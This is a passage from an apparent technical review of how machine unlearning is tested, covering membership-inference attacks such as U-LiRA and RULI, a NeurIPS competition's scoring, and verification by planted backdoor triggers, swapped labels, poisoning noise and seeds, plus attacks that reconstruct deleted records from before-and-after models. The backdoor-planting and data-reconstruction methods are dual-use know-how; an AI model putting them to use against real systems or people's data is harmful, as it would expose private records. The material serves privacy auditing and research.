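Unlearning also reduced the privacy of people who had not requested deletion. After SCRUB or Sparsity, U-LiRA's membership predictions were more confident for over half of the retained photographs. For NegGrad+, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, the share was nearly 70%. All three methods train further on the retain set, so the model probably fits those photographs more closely than before.

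### When a cheap attack is enough

The population attack and U-LiRA ranked the unlearning methods in a similar order. Hayes and colleagues conclude that a low-compute attack may be able to show which of two methods is better, even if it underestimates how much of the forgotten data's influence both leave in the model. *Improving Unlearning with Model Updates Probably Aligned with Gradients* (2025) relies on this finding to justify using simple attacks, because it aims to measure how much an add-on improves existing methods.

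Ranking unlearning methods with a population attack is reasonable for a rough comparison, but the ranking may not hold under U-LiRA. A method that treated half of its records like A and half like B would rank first under a population attack and near the bottom under U-LiRA. The population attack did consistently understate how well an attacker could do, since U-LiRA beat it by a large margin for every unlearning method Hayes and colleagues tested.

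### Unlearning in PaLM 2

Hayes and colleagues also tested PaLM 2, a Google language model. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 ordinary prompts and responses plus 300 made-up ones: 100 random strings, 100 pieces of private information, such as a fictional person's salary, and 100 false answers, such as a claim that the moon is partly cheddar cheese. The model could complete every made-up prompt with the expected response, so it had memorised them. The researchers then removed one group of 100 at a time, either by raising the loss on that group or by training further on the remaining data.

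U-LiRA's accuracy stayed at about 80% or higher for the private information and the false answers, no matter how long the unlearning ran. The population attack was far less successful. For random strings, U-LiRA's accuracy fell sharply after two passes of unlearning and then climbed back to its original level because the procedure had overshot.

Stopping earlier for each string did not solve the problem. Hayes and colleagues tried leaving a string out of further updates once its probability had fallen to the average for models that had never seen it. But unlearning the other strings kept lowering the probabilities of those already left out, perhaps because the model was learning to give a high loss to any random string. U-LiRA's accuracy was still above 75% when they stopped.

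These figures probably overstate what remained of the removed records. The "out" models had trained only on the 1,000 ordinary examples, so they lacked the other 200 made-up examples, which the unlearned models still contained. They had also never undergone unlearning. U-LiRA could exploit either difference. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, both sets of shadow models came from the pool of unlearned models, so this problem did not arise. Ruling it out for PaLM 2 would require "out" models that also trained on the other 200 examples and then went through the same unlearning procedure.

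### Choosing the records most at risk

In *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025) built this kind of comparison into an attack called RULI. They also chose different records to test from Hayes and colleagues, who had removed random photographs from one class. Models memorise some photographs far more than others, and a random sample contains few of the worst cases.

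To find those cases, Naderloui and colleagues ran ordinary LiRA with 256 shadow models. Of 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, 627 were *vulnerable*, meaning that LiRA could identify them as members at a false positive rate of 0.01%. LiRA performed close to chance on 16,586 others, which the researchers called *protected*. A random sample of 600 photographs would contain only about 15 vulnerable ones.

RULI needs fewer shadow models, 90 for CIFAR-10, and replaces the Gaussian with a smooth curve that can take any shape. Hayes and colleagues had shown that assuming a Gaussian can lower U-LiRA's accuracy. In an artificial example where unlearning produced scores with two peaks, its accuracy was about 58% with a Gaussian and nearly 80% with a flexible curve. For one real photograph, it was 50.1% with the Gaussian, which looks like chance, and 55.6% without it.

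The table shows RULI's true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate on CIFAR-10. In the last column, the forget set mixes vulnerable and protected photographs, but the attack targets only the vulnerable ones. GA+ raises the loss on the forget set and then trains on the retain set to repair the damage.

| Method | Random photographs | Vulnerable only | Vulnerable, mixed with protected |
|---|---|---|---|
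| Sparsity | 1% | 1% | 1.9% |
| SCRUB | 3% | 5% | 8.5% |
| NegGrad+ | 4% | 21% | 18.5% |
| GA+ | 7% | 6% | 22.8% |

Testing only random photographs would therefore reveal about a third of the leakage that GA+ left in the worst cases. GA+ also exceeded 20% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Naderloui and colleagues suspect that mixing makes unlearning harder because each update averages over a batch of photographs and may not change the model enough to remove the vulnerable ones. To test this, they sorted the forget set so that each batch contained photographs the model had memorised to a similar degree. The true positive rate for SCRUB fell to 3%, which supports their explanation. A developer would need a way to estimate memorisation to do the same.

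Individual figures in the table are uncertain because each comes from a single training and unlearning run with a few hundred photographs. With 250 held-out photographs, for example, a 1% false positive rate means two or three false alarms. Naderloui and colleagues averaged over ten runs when they compared RULI with their own version of U-LiRA. These are the results for SCRUB:

| Attack | Target photographs | Accuracy | True positives at 1% false positives |
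|---|---|---|---|
| U-LiRA | Random, from one class | 53.8% | 1.1% |
| RULI | Random, from one class | 53.3% | 1.7% |
| U-LiRA | Vulnerable, mixed with protected | 62.8% | 8.6% |
| RULI | Vulnerable, mixed with protected | 65.5% | 11.8% |

Most of the improvement comes from the choice of photographs rather than the new attack. For Sparsity, U-LiRA was slightly more accurate than RULI on the vulnerable photographs (55.7% versus 54.4%).

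Selecting vulnerable records also provides a positive control. LiRA could identify these photographs when a model had trained on them, so a null result after unlearning is informative. Naderloui and colleagues also checked that the removed and held-out photographs were alike. A classifier given only the photographs distinguished the two groups with 52% accuracy. The results suit a legal standard that must hold for every person, though they do not describe a typical person in the dataset.

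RULI also worked on text. The researchers fine-tuned two small language models, GPT2-small and Pythia-70m, on Wikipedia articles (the WikiText-103 dataset), trained them to memorise seven-token sequences (tokens are words or parts of words), and then removed some of the sequences. In a test on 250 removed and 250 unused sequences, RULI identified up to 54% of the removed ones at a 1% false positive rate.

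### Leakage and closeness to retraining

RULI separates two questions that U-LiRA can mix up, by comparing three kinds of shadow model:

- models that trained on the record and then unlearned it;
- models that never trained on the record but did unlearn other records;
- models that never trained on the record and have not undergone any unlearning.

The test for *privacy leakage* compares the first kind of model with the second. Both have gone through unlearning, which matches the situation of an outsider who holds an unlearned model and wants to know whether a certain record was among those removed. The test for *efficacy* compares the first kind with the third to check whether the unlearned model treats the record as a retrained model would. This test requires query access to both an unlearned and a retrained model, so it is an audit rather than a realistic attack.

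The two tests can disagree. With vulnerable photographs mixed among protected ones, RULI gave these results:

| Method | Leakage: accuracy | Leakage: true positives at 1% false positives | Efficacy: accuracy | Efficacy: true positives at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparsity | 54.4% | 1.4% | 81.1% | 23.3% |
| SCRUB | 65.5% | 11.8% | 67.4% | 8.8% |

Sparsity does better on leakage, since an outsider can hardly tell whose photographs it removed, but much worse on efficacy, since its model is easy to distinguish from a retrained one. It probably changed how the model treats photographs in general, so the model responds similarly to removed and never-used photographs, but responds to both differently than a retrained model would.

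Accuracy on retained photographs supports this explanation. A retrained model correctly classified 96% of the vulnerable photographs that stayed in the training data. Accuracy on these photographs was 70% after SCRUB and 45% after Sparsity. Both methods had erased much of what the model had learned from people who did not ask for deletion.

The efficacy test is more relevant when the goal is exact unlearning, but it counts every side effect as a failure, even one that reveals nothing about the removed records. The leakage test is narrower and matters to someone who wants to hide that their data was ever used for training. A developer can make either method look better by choosing which of the two tests to report.

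### Scoring a competition record by record

In 2023, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS used per-example tests to rank 1,121 teams. *Are we making progress in unlearning?* (Triantafillou, Kairouz and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and the results. The organisers trained a ResNet-18 to estimate people's ages from photographs of their faces, then asked entrants to make it unlearn all the photographs of certain people, about 2% of the training set.

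The organisers scored each entry as follows:

1. Run the submitted unlearning algorithm 512 times on the original model, and train 512 models without the forget set.
2. For one removed photograph, collect the logit score from each of the 1,024 models.
3. Try many rules for telling the unlearned models from the retrained ones. Some rules use a single cut-off, and others use two and check whether the score lies between them.
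4. Keep the most successful rule and convert its error rates into an estimate of *ε*, the measure used in certified removal. An *ε* of zero means that the two groups of scores are indistinguishable.
5. Award points for the photograph, halving them for each further 0.5 of *ε*.
6. Repeat for every removed photograph, average the points, and multiply by the model's accuracy on the retain set and on new photographs, each divided by a retrained model's accuracy.

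Like RULI's efficacy test, this test compares unlearned and retrained models on the same photograph, so it does not need held-out photographs that resemble the removed ones. The rules with two cut-offs mattered because some algorithms produced scores with the same centre as the retrained models' scores but a narrower spread.

Unlearning also had to take no more than about a fifth as long as retraining. The organisers kept the details of their attacks secret so that entrants could not design algorithms to defeat those particular tests.

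Several of the best entries scored higher than published methods such as SCRUB. The entry with the best forgetting score set 99% of the model's weights to zero and lost a lot of accuracy. Triantafillou and colleagues point out that the entrants had spent the competition improving this score, while the published methods were designed for other aims. When the researchers applied the algorithms to a dataset of handwritten characters with little or no retuning, only some of the top entries still beat the published methods.

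Comparisons of average accuracy on the forget set, a common measure, agreed poorly with the per-example scores. Methods with similar accuracy gaps from the retrained model often had very different scores. Opposite errors can cancel out here too, because a model that classifies some removed photographs too well and others too badly can still match the retrained model's average accuracy.

### How much the attacker knows

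The attacker in these tests knows the training algorithm and the unlearning procedure, including its settings, and has data similar to the training data and enough computing power to train dozens or hundreds of models. Few outsiders have all of that, so one could object that a successful attack is weak evidence of what would happen to a deployed model.

Some of this knowledge matters less than it seems. Carlini and colleagues found that LiRA worked just as well when the shadow models and the target shared no training records. The settings of the unlearning procedure may matter more. When Naderloui and colleagues ran one fewer unlearning step in a CIFAR-100 test, the true positive rate rose to 24.5%. If one step can change the scores that much, an outsider who guesses the settings wrong may fit the wrong curves.

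Hayes and colleagues accept that the attack may be unrealistic, but argue that privacy is a worst-case property, so an evaluation should approximate the best possible attacker as closely as it can. This is a good argument for checking a deletion. A developer who audits a model already has the algorithm, the settings and the data, and so has no reason to test with less. If a well-informed attacker fails, a less informed one with the same access will probably fail too.

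The objection is stronger when someone uses a successful attack to estimate harm. European regulators ask what people could find out by means they are reasonably likely to use, which may not include training 256 copies of a large model. A high U-LiRA score shows that traces of the records remain, but not that anyone is likely to exploit them. *Revisiting Privacy Leakage in Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes a related distinction between attacks for evaluation, where the hoped-for result is a low success rate on removed records, and attacks meant to demonstrate a privacy risk, where the hoped-for result is a high one.

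That paper also notes that U-LiRA compares removed records only with unseen ones and leaves out those that stay in the model. Hayes and colleagues did try a version with all three groups. Retained photographs were easy to recognise, and most errors came from confusing removed photographs with unseen ones.

### The cost of testing

The main obstacle to using these attacks is the computation they require. *Signal-Guided Optimization for Machine Unlearning* (2026) repeats the full design with 128 shadow and 128 target models, and calls U-LiRA the strongest per-record benchmark for unlearning so far. Training that many models is practical for CIFAR-10, where Carlini and colleagues trained a model in six minutes, but not for a large language model.

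The obvious way to reduce computation is to train fewer shadow models. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) runs U-LiRA with three unlearned and three retrained shadow models and reports accuracies from 68% to 98% for the removal of a whole class. The attack evidently found a strong signal, but a null result from so few models would be hard to interpret, because it might only mean that the Gaussians were fitted badly. When a standard deviation is estimated from three Gaussian scores, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from half to six times the estimate. With 128 scores, the error is usually within about 12%.

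RULI saves computation by using each shadow model in several roles. One model can unlearn some of the target records, retain others and never train on the rest. For 1,200 target records with 30 unlearned shadow models each, Naderloui and colleagues estimate that RULI takes 36 times as much computation as training a single shadow model, compared with about 270 times for U-LiRA. That estimate does not seem to include the 256 models they used to find the vulnerable photographs.

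LiRA also has an *offline* version that skips the "in" models. It tests only whether a record's score is unusually high for a record that the model wasn't trained on. This works well in ordinary membership inference, where Carlini and colleagues found that it lost at most a fifth of the true positives at a 0.1% false positive rate. It is riskier for unlearning because it would catch record A, whose score is too high after unlearning, but miss record B, whose score is too low. A tester would need to check for both unusually high and unusually low scores.

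Computing the ratio of test loss to training loss takes even less compute because it needs no attack. The ratio roughly indicates how much a model leaks overall, but not whether a particular record is still detectable. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) applies a test like LiRA's to records planted in the training data, using only the unlearned model.

Triantafillou and colleagues found that several designs requiring less compute gave nearly the same ranking as their most thorough one, which needed 20,480 original and 20,480 retrained models for each full comparison. The exception was the design requiring the least compute, which was used in the competition and starts all 512 unlearning runs from the same original model. It underrated one of the leading entries, perhaps because that algorithm adds no random noise and so depends heavily on its starting point.

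Even the least compute-intensive design required 512 retrained models, while a developer who retrained to delete the data would need only one. Triantafillou and colleagues acknowledge that testing every deletion this way would defeat the purpose of approximate unlearning. A developer could instead test an algorithm thoroughly once and rely on it for later requests, but only with strong evidence that it works equally well on new forget sets. The results on handwritten characters are a reason for caution, as is RULI's finding that the same algorithm can leak several times as much when the forget set contains vulnerable records.

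## Tests with records planted in the training data

Per-example attacks need dozens or hundreds of shadow models because an ordinary record changes a model very little. A tester who can add records before training can use less computation by planting some that leave a trace strong enough to find in a single model. Cao and Yang's pollution tests worked this way. RULI instead searches for records that a model happens to memorise. Planting records also makes the positive control simple, because the tester can look for the trace after training and again after the records are removed.

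### A trigger that only its owner knows

One design comes from research on *backdoor attacks*, in which someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training pictures and gives them all the same wrong label. The model learns to give that label to any picture with the trigger and treats other pictures normally. Sommer, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Probabilistic Verification of Machine Unlearning*, turned this into a way for users to check whether a company has stopped using their data:

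1. The user secretly picks four pixels and a target label at random.
2. In half of her pictures, she sets those pixels to a fixed value and changes the label to the target. She then uploads all her pictures.
3. Once the company has trained its model, she submits new pictures with the trigger and records how often the model gives the target label. This rate is *p*.
4. She repeats this with a different random trigger to estimate *q*, the rate for a model that has never seen her trigger.
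5. She requests deletion and later submits more pictures with her own trigger. A rate near *p* suggests that the company still uses her data, and a rate near *q* suggests that it does not.

She needs an anonymous connection for the last step, because a company that recognised her could answer her queries with a model trained without her data and keep using the old one for everyone else.

In the experiments below, 5% of users planted triggers. The last column gives the rate when the company used Neural Cleanse, a defence that searches for likely triggers and retrains the model to ignore them.

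| Dataset | Classes | Trigger works, data kept | Trigger works, data deleted | Data kept, company uses defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 10 | 95.6% | 11.0% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95.7% | 7.8% | 75.9% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 93.9% | 0.08% | 85.2% |
| AG News (news articles) | 4 | 95.6% | 26.5% | not tested |

The rates for deleted data were close to those of random guessing, and the defence left a wide gap between kept and deleted data. The triggers had little effect on the model's ordinary performance. On CIFAR-10, for example, accuracy fell from 91.0% to 90.5%.

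However, the researchers deleted no data in these experiments. Most of the "deleted" users were people whose data they had left out of training from the start, and for ImageNet they tried new triggers. The results therefore show that the test can distinguish between a company that retrains and one that does nothing. Sommer and colleagues suggest using the test on approximate unlearning too, but did not try this.

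### Ten queries and a cut-off

Suppose a trigger works 90% of the time if the company has kept the data and 10% of the time if it has deleted them. The user submits ten pictures and concludes "kept" if at least five receive the target label. If *r* is the rate at which the trigger works, the chance of exactly *k* successes is

P(*k*) = C(10, *k*) × *r^k* × (1 − *r*)^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* pictures out of ten. With *r* = 0.1, five or more successes occur about 0.16% of the time, so the user wrongly concludes "kept" in about one case in 600. With *r* = 0.9, four or fewer successes occur about 0.015% of the time, which is how often she wrongly concludes "deleted".

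Raising the cut-off to six swaps the two error rates. That would fit the approach of Sommer and colleagues, who first limit the risk of falsely accusing the company to 0.1% and then choose the cut-off. With 30 queries and the average rates for CIFAR-10, they calculate a 4 × 10⁻²⁴ chance of failing to detect data that the company has kept.

Real tests are less reliable than the formula implies. It assumes that every query is an independent trial with the same chance of success, but all the queries go to one model and carry one trigger. If another user has chosen a similar trigger and the same target label, the model may assign that label to nearly every test picture from someone whose data it was not trained on. Sommer and colleagues found a few such users.

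Suppose such a collision affects 2% of users, so that their triggers always work, while other users' triggers work 8.2% of the time. The average success rate is still 10%, but the risk of a false accusation in the ten-query test rises from 0.16% to about 2.1%. Sending a hundred queries would hardly help, because the affected users would get the same wrong result each time.

When Sommer and colleagues allowed for differences between users, they estimated that a single user whose data had been kept would fail to detect this 3.8% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 8.1% of the time on AG News. Pooling the results of three users reduced these rates to below 0.001% on CIFAR-10 and to 0.04% on AG News. Pooling works only if the users' tests fail for unrelated reasons, which would not be true if the company had a defence that suppressed every trigger.

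*TruVRF* (2024) points out that if a company removes only some of a user's records, a trigger test may show that some remain but not how many.

### Cats labelled as dogs

Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Evaluations for Inexact Machine Unlearning*, planted a confusion between two whole classes instead of a secret trigger. They swapped the labels of 2,000 cats and 2,000 dogs in a set of 40,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures, then trained a 110-layer network on that set. The 4,000 mislabelled pictures were the forget set. After unlearning, they counted how many of these pictures the model still assigned to the wrong one of the two classes, to measure what it had memorised. They repeated the count with new pictures of cats and dogs to measure how far the confusion had spread.

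The two approximate methods in the table continue training the last 10 or 50 layers on the retain set and leave the earlier layers unchanged.

| Model | Planted pictures confused (of 4,000) | New pictures confused (of 2,000) | Error on all test pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3,016 | 927 | 16.0% |
| Last 10 layers trained further | 1,226 | 335 | 10.2% |
| Last 50 layers trained further | 569 | 229 | 9.3% |
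| Retrained | 390 | 184 | 9.3% |

Cats and dogs look alike, so even the retrained model confuses 390 of the planted pictures. The ten-layer method leaves 32% of the confusion above that baseline, and the fifty-layer method leaves 7%. The fifty-layer method matches retraining on overall test error, so that measure would not have revealed the remaining 7%.

When Goel and colleagues removed a whole class and retrained only the last layer from scratch, the model looked the same as a fully retrained one on other tests in the same study. The label-confusion test showed that the earlier layers still held a lot of information about the forget set. It worked best with classes that look alike. Mislabelling 1% of the dataset was enough to detect memorised labels, but detecting an effect on new pictures took about 5%.

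A large excess of confused pictures is strong evidence that unlearning failed, because training without the mislabelled pictures would not produce it. Passing is weaker evidence of success, and Goel and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. They leave open what score should count as a pass. A model can also improve its score by learning more about cats and dogs from the retain set, so the score reflects new learning as well as removal. Goel and colleagues argue that unlearning methods need this ability to learn, since a retrained model would also distinguish the two classes better than the original.

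A follow-up, *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024), uses the same test for a developer who has found only some of the bad records. Retraining on the retain set is no longer the right standard in this case, because that set still contains mislabelled pictures. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get much worse when the developer has identified less than 80% of the manipulated records. Someone who plants records to test a deletion should therefore include all of them in the request, because a surviving trace might otherwise come from records nobody asked to remove.

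### Noise that can be recognised later

Wrong labels damage the model, and a tester can avoid them. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, added faint random noise to some training pictures, left the labels alone and kept a copy of the noise. To check a model for traces of a picture's noise, they computed

*I* = ⟨*g*, *ξ*⟩ / (*ε*‖*g*‖)

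Here *ξ* is the noise, *ε* is its standard deviation, and *g* is the gradient of the model's loss at the clean picture, which is the change in pixels that raises the loss fastest. The angle brackets mean multiplying *g* and *ξ* pixel by pixel and adding up the results. If the model never trained on the noise, *g* and *ξ* are unrelated, and *I* follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noisy picture shifts the mean, probably because it lowers the loss in the direction of the noise.

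The researchers planted noise in 750 CIFAR-10 pictures, 1.5% of the training set. The mean score was 0.346 away from zero in the original model, compared with 0.013 for fresh noise. They then ran noisy gradient descent, which trains further on the retain set and adds random noise to each update. The mean was still 0.234 away from zero afterwards, so about two thirds of the signal remained.

This signal is very weak for any one picture. At a false positive rate of 1%, a shift of 0.346 identifies only about 2.4% of the planted pictures, and a shift of 0.234 only 1.8%. The mean of 750 scores is much more informative, since chance would typically move it by only about 0.04. The test can therefore show that traces of the group remain, but it can hardly be used to identify which pictures they come from.

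It takes about half a minute on an image classifier and needs no shadow models. However, the tester needs the model's gradients, which companies rarely give to outsiders.

Pawelczyk and colleagues also tried three other kinds of poison: hidden triggers, changes meant to make the model misclassify one chosen test picture, and changes meant to lower its accuracy in general. They tested eight approximate methods, each with a tenth of the compute used for the original training. None removed every kind of poison. Most of the methods looked successful under an ordinary loss attack, but that attack found so few records at a 1% false positive rate that its null results were weak evidence of unlearning.

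A method's success depended heavily on the type of poison. With 1,250 pictures designed to lower accuracy, the original model scored 69.6%, compared with 89.2% for a model retrained without them. Continuing to train on the retain set raised the original model's accuracy to 86.7%, but this method typically failed against the noise and against the poisons aimed at one test picture. SCRUB raised accuracy to 84.2%, recovering about three quarters of the loss, which contradicts the paper's claim that it "completely fails" to repair the general loss of accuracy.

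The poison aimed at a single test picture was also unreliable as a test. In 71.2% of cases it failed to change the model's prediction before any unlearning, so those cases could not show whether unlearning removed the poison's effect.

*MUBox* (2025) likewise found that how well unlearning worked varied greatly with the type and setting of the poison. Xue and colleagues warn that because a model can pass one test and fail another, a company could publish only the results that make it look compliant.

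Pawelczyk and colleagues propose two reasons why poisons are hard to remove. Poisoned records may shift the model more than the same number of ordinary records, and in directions that further training on clean data hardly affects. Their evidence comes from simple linear models built on a network's features, so it may not apply to whole networks. If it does, judging an unlearning method by its failure to remove poison would overestimate how much influence ordinary records still have.

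### When the planted record goes first

The opposite error is more worrying for someone who wants her data deleted. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *SMS* that a planted record may disappear from the model while genuine ones remain. Retraining avoids this problem because it leaves out every record in the request. An approximate method might break the link between four pixels and a label but barely change what the model has learned from the user's real photographs. The user would see her trigger stop working and wrongly conclude that the model had forgotten her photographs too.

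Wang and colleagues' evidence for this is weaker than the argument. They ran an approximate method on a model trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and found that accuracy fell quickly on the planted records but slowly on the genuine records to be removed. However, a retrained model would also classify about 99% of those genuine digits correctly, so high accuracy on them does not show that the model still depends on them. The objection still holds, because approximate methods do not guarantee that a model will forget both kinds of record together.

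Their remedy is to put the mark inside the genuine records. The user blends a faint *seed*, such as a small digit, into her pictures and leaves the labels unchanged. A network trained only to predict labels might ignore the seed, so SMS adds a second task:

1. The company trains one network to predict each picture's label and also to reconstruct the picture.
2. The user trains a small classifier to recognise her seed in the reconstructions.
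3. She submits her seeded pictures and confirms that the seed appears.
4. After the deletion, she submits them again and checks whether it has gone.

Wang and colleagues compared SMS with an earlier trigger-based test, using seeds in 0.6% of the training data. They measured how often each test reported that the marked data were in use. To delete data, they used SISA, an exact unlearning method.

| Dataset | SMS before | SMS after | Trigger test before | Trigger test after |
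|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10 | 97.7% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| CelebA | 95.4% | 3.4% | 93.3% | 92.9% |

The trigger test gave the correct answer, although its result looks like a complete failure. The researchers had asked for only some genuine records to be deleted, so the separate records with triggers were still in the training data. The comparison shows that a trigger test cannot check whether particular genuine records were deleted. It does not show whether approximate unlearning removes triggers first.

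The seeds also vanished after approximate unlearning. Wang and colleagues infer that the model had lost the genuine records too, arguing that reconstructing a picture requires far more information than predicting its label. That may make the seed a better indicator than a trigger, but the seed might still disappear while the genuine records remain. They acknowledge that a dishonest company could erase the seed and leave the rest of the record intact. An honest company's approximate method might do the same by accident. To rule this out, they would need to show that the seed survives in models known to have kept the genuine records.

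Hiding the seed from the company is also difficult. At a fifth of full strength, the seed was almost invisible, but the test detected it only 65.7% of the time on CIFAR-10, even before unlearning.

### The price of planting

Planted records can make a model worse for everyone who uses it. Goel and colleagues' swapped labels raised the test error from 9.3% to 16.0%. Most of the added errors were in the cat and dog classes, and the error on the other eight classes rose only from 6.4% to 6.9%. If unlearning fails, some of this damage remains. Triggers reduce accuracy much less, but anyone who discovers one can use it to control the model's answers. SMS slightly improved accuracy in most tests, but training took about 40% longer than without verification.

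The tester must also be allowed, or at least able, to alter the data. Sommer and colleagues' method requires users to control their data before uploading it and to have at least a few tens of examples. A patient whose hospital supplies her scans directly to a developer cannot use it. Companies have good reasons to remove triggers, since attackers use them too. *TruVRF* notes that defences applied during training may erase the trigger, which would make the data look deleted. A user who checks her trigger before requesting deletion will notice that it has been erased and know that the test is useless.

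These tests work only if someone planted records in the training data before the model was trained. Developers are in the best position to do this. Sommer and colleagues suggest that a company could plant triggers itself to look for bugs in its deletion process. If the target label is one that the product never uses, the company can recognise and discard any answer that a trigger produces.

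## Attacks that compare the model before and after removal

Someone who kept the earlier version of a model may be able to recover a deleted record even if the final model passes every test for it. If the bookshop deletes Ana's divorce guide, the guide's similarities to her three other books all fall at once, and anyone who saved the old similarity table can infer what she removed. Cao and Yang's test on LensKit did not cover this case, because their attacker had saved the table before the user added the rating. An attacker who had saved it while it included the rating would have found the same changes as in their successful attack, with the signs reversed.

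Outsiders can get the old and new versions of a model. People keep downloaded copies of models with public parameters, and users of an online model can save its answers. According to *TRACE* (2026), developers also commonly keep old versions for audits and in case they need to undo an update.

### Why retraining singles out a record

Gao, Garg and colleagues (2022), in *Deletion Inference, Reconstruction, and Compliance in Machine (Un)Learning*, prove that exact retraining can point to the deleted record. Suppose training always finds the model with the lowest total loss. The retrained model minimises the loss on the retained records, so their average loss cannot rise. But the original model had the lowest possible total over all the records, so any improvement on the retained ones must come with at least as large a rise on the removed one. With *n* records in the original data,

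*δ*_removed ≥ −(*n* − 1) × *δ*_retained ≥ 0

where *δ*_removed is the change in the removed record's loss and *δ*_retained is the average change for the others. Neural network training rarely finds the exact minimum, so for networks this is only a rough guide.

The attacker receives two training records, one of which the developer has deleted, and picks the one whose loss rose more after the deletion. On two regression datasets, with 506 and 442 records, the attacker chose correctly 99.8% of the time for linear regression, 100% for decision trees, and 80% and 72% for a neural network, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers retrained every model in full. The task is easier than ordinary membership inference because the attacker knows that one of the two records was deleted. A single record also affects the model more in a dataset of 500 than in one of a million.

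### Membership from two sets of answers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *When Machine Unlearning Jeopardizes Privacy*, built an attack that needs only the probabilities a classifier gives to each class. It works like this:

1. The attacker trains a shadow model on data similar to the real training data.
2. The attacker deletes one record, retrains the shadow model, and repeats this for other records. Chen and colleagues used 20 shadow models and 100 deletions from each.
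3. For each deleted record, the attacker collects the probabilities from the shadow models before and after deletion. The attacker does the same for records that neither version trained on.
4. The attacker trains a classifier to distinguish the two groups, using either both sets of probabilities or the differences between them.
5. The attacker queries both versions of the real model about a record and applies the classifier.

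The table shows some of the results for exact retraining after a single deletion. Adult and Insta-NY contain tabular categorical data, and the other two datasets contain images.

| Dataset and model | AUC of an ordinary attack on the original | AUC of the attack on both versions |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, decision tree | 0.497 | 0.882 |
| Adult, neural network | 0.503 | 0.506 |
| Insta-NY, logistic regression | 0.490 | 0.983 |
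| MNIST, small image network | 0.496 | 0.511 |
| CIFAR-10, DenseNet | 0.630 | 0.881 |

The ordinary attack could not detect the records in the Adult decision tree or the Insta-NY model, so the people in those datasets were fairly safe until a deletion let an attacker compare the model before and after. Chen and colleagues suspect that decision trees are especially vulnerable because removing one record can change their structure. Comparing versions hardly helped with the Adult neural network or the MNIST model, probably because removing one record barely changed their outputs.

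The attack worked nearly as well when the attacker's data came from a different source than the target model's training data. Shadow models trained on Insta-NY gave an AUC of 0.982 against logistic regression models trained on Insta-LA, compared with 0.986 against models trained on Insta-NY.

### Reconstructing a record from a regression model

An attacker who has the model's parameters from before and after removal may be able to recover the entire record if the model is simple. In *Reconstruction Attacks on Machine Unlearning* (2024), Bertran, Tang and colleagues demonstrated this on models they had fully retrained.

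Linear regression predicts an outcome *y* by multiplying each input in a list *x* by a parameter and adding up the results. Let *X* be the table of all training inputs, with one row per record, and *Y* the list of outcomes. The parameters with the smallest total squared error satisfy

*C θ*_before = *XᵀY*, where *C* = *XᵀX*

Removing the record (*x*, *y*) takes its terms out of both sides, so the retrained parameters satisfy

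(*C* − *xxᵀ*) *θ*_after = *XᵀY* − *xy*

Subtracting one equation from the other and rearranging gives

*C*(*θ*_before − *θ*_after) = (*y* − *xᵀθ*_after) *x*

The bracket on the right is a single number, the retrained model's error on the removed record, so the left side is proportional to the removed input. Most regression models include a constant input of 1, so the attacker can recover the removed input by dividing the left side by its entry for that constant.

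For example, suppose an insurer predicts customers' yearly claims, in thousands of euros, from their number of chronic illnesses. Three customers have 0, 1 and 2 illnesses and claims of 0, 1 and 2. A fourth has 3 illnesses and claims of 13. Each customer's input is a pair, the number of illnesses and the constant 1. The best fit for all four customers is

claims = 4 × illnesses − 2

After the fourth customer leaves, the model is claims = illnesses. Its two parameters have changed from (4, −2) to (1, 0), and subtracting the new values from the old gives (3, −2).

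The matrix *C* has rows (14, 6) and (6, 4), where 14 is the sum of the squared illness counts, 6 is the sum of the counts, and 4 is the number of customers. Multiplying *C* by (3, −2) gives (30, 10), and dividing by 10 gives (3, 1), so the deleted customer had three illnesses. The divisor, 10, is the retrained model's error on her. That model predicts claims of 3, so her claims were 13.

An outsider would not know *C* but can estimate it from similar people. If five members of the public have 0, 1, 1, 2 and 3 illnesses, the estimate has rows (15, 7) and (7, 5). The product is (31, 11), and dividing 31 by 11 gives about 2.8 illnesses, which is close enough to guess the right number. The attack fails if the retrained model predicts the removed record perfectly, because the parameters then do not change.

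Bertran and colleagues' published formula divides the error by an extra factor, which would be correct only if *C* excluded the removed record. The mistake doesn't affect the result, because finding the scale cancels the extra factor.

Other models have no such exact formula, so the attack approximates the change with one step of Newton's method. This replaces *C* with the second derivatives of the total loss and recovers the gradient of the loss on the removed record. For a linear classifier, that gradient is proportional to the record's inputs. The reconstructions were nearly perfect for regression models of income in three US states. They were less accurate for logistic regression and support vector machines, but many were still close to the original. The attack also produced recognisable copies of deleted pictures from classifiers trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes)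 and CIFAR-10, even though the CIFAR-10 classifiers were only 40% to 50% accurate.

Bertran and colleagues also ran LiRA on linear models of the same income data, using 64 shadow models, and it did little better than guessing. An auditor who tested only one version of the model would therefore probably have found no sign of a record that an attacker with both versions could reconstruct.

*Learn What You Want to Unlearn* (2024) applies the idea to deep networks. According to *TRACE*, this attack uses the change in parameters in place of the removed image's gradient, then searches for an image that would produce that gradient.

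### Recovering deleted text

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Gold Standard*, extracted deleted passages from language models after exact unlearning. They fine-tuned a model on a collection of texts, then fine-tuned a fresh copy without a tenth of them. The attacker knew the first half of each deleted passage and tried to reproduce the rest word for word. To choose the next word, the attack combines the probabilities from the two models:

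log *q* = log *p*_after + *w*(log *p*_before − log *p*_after)

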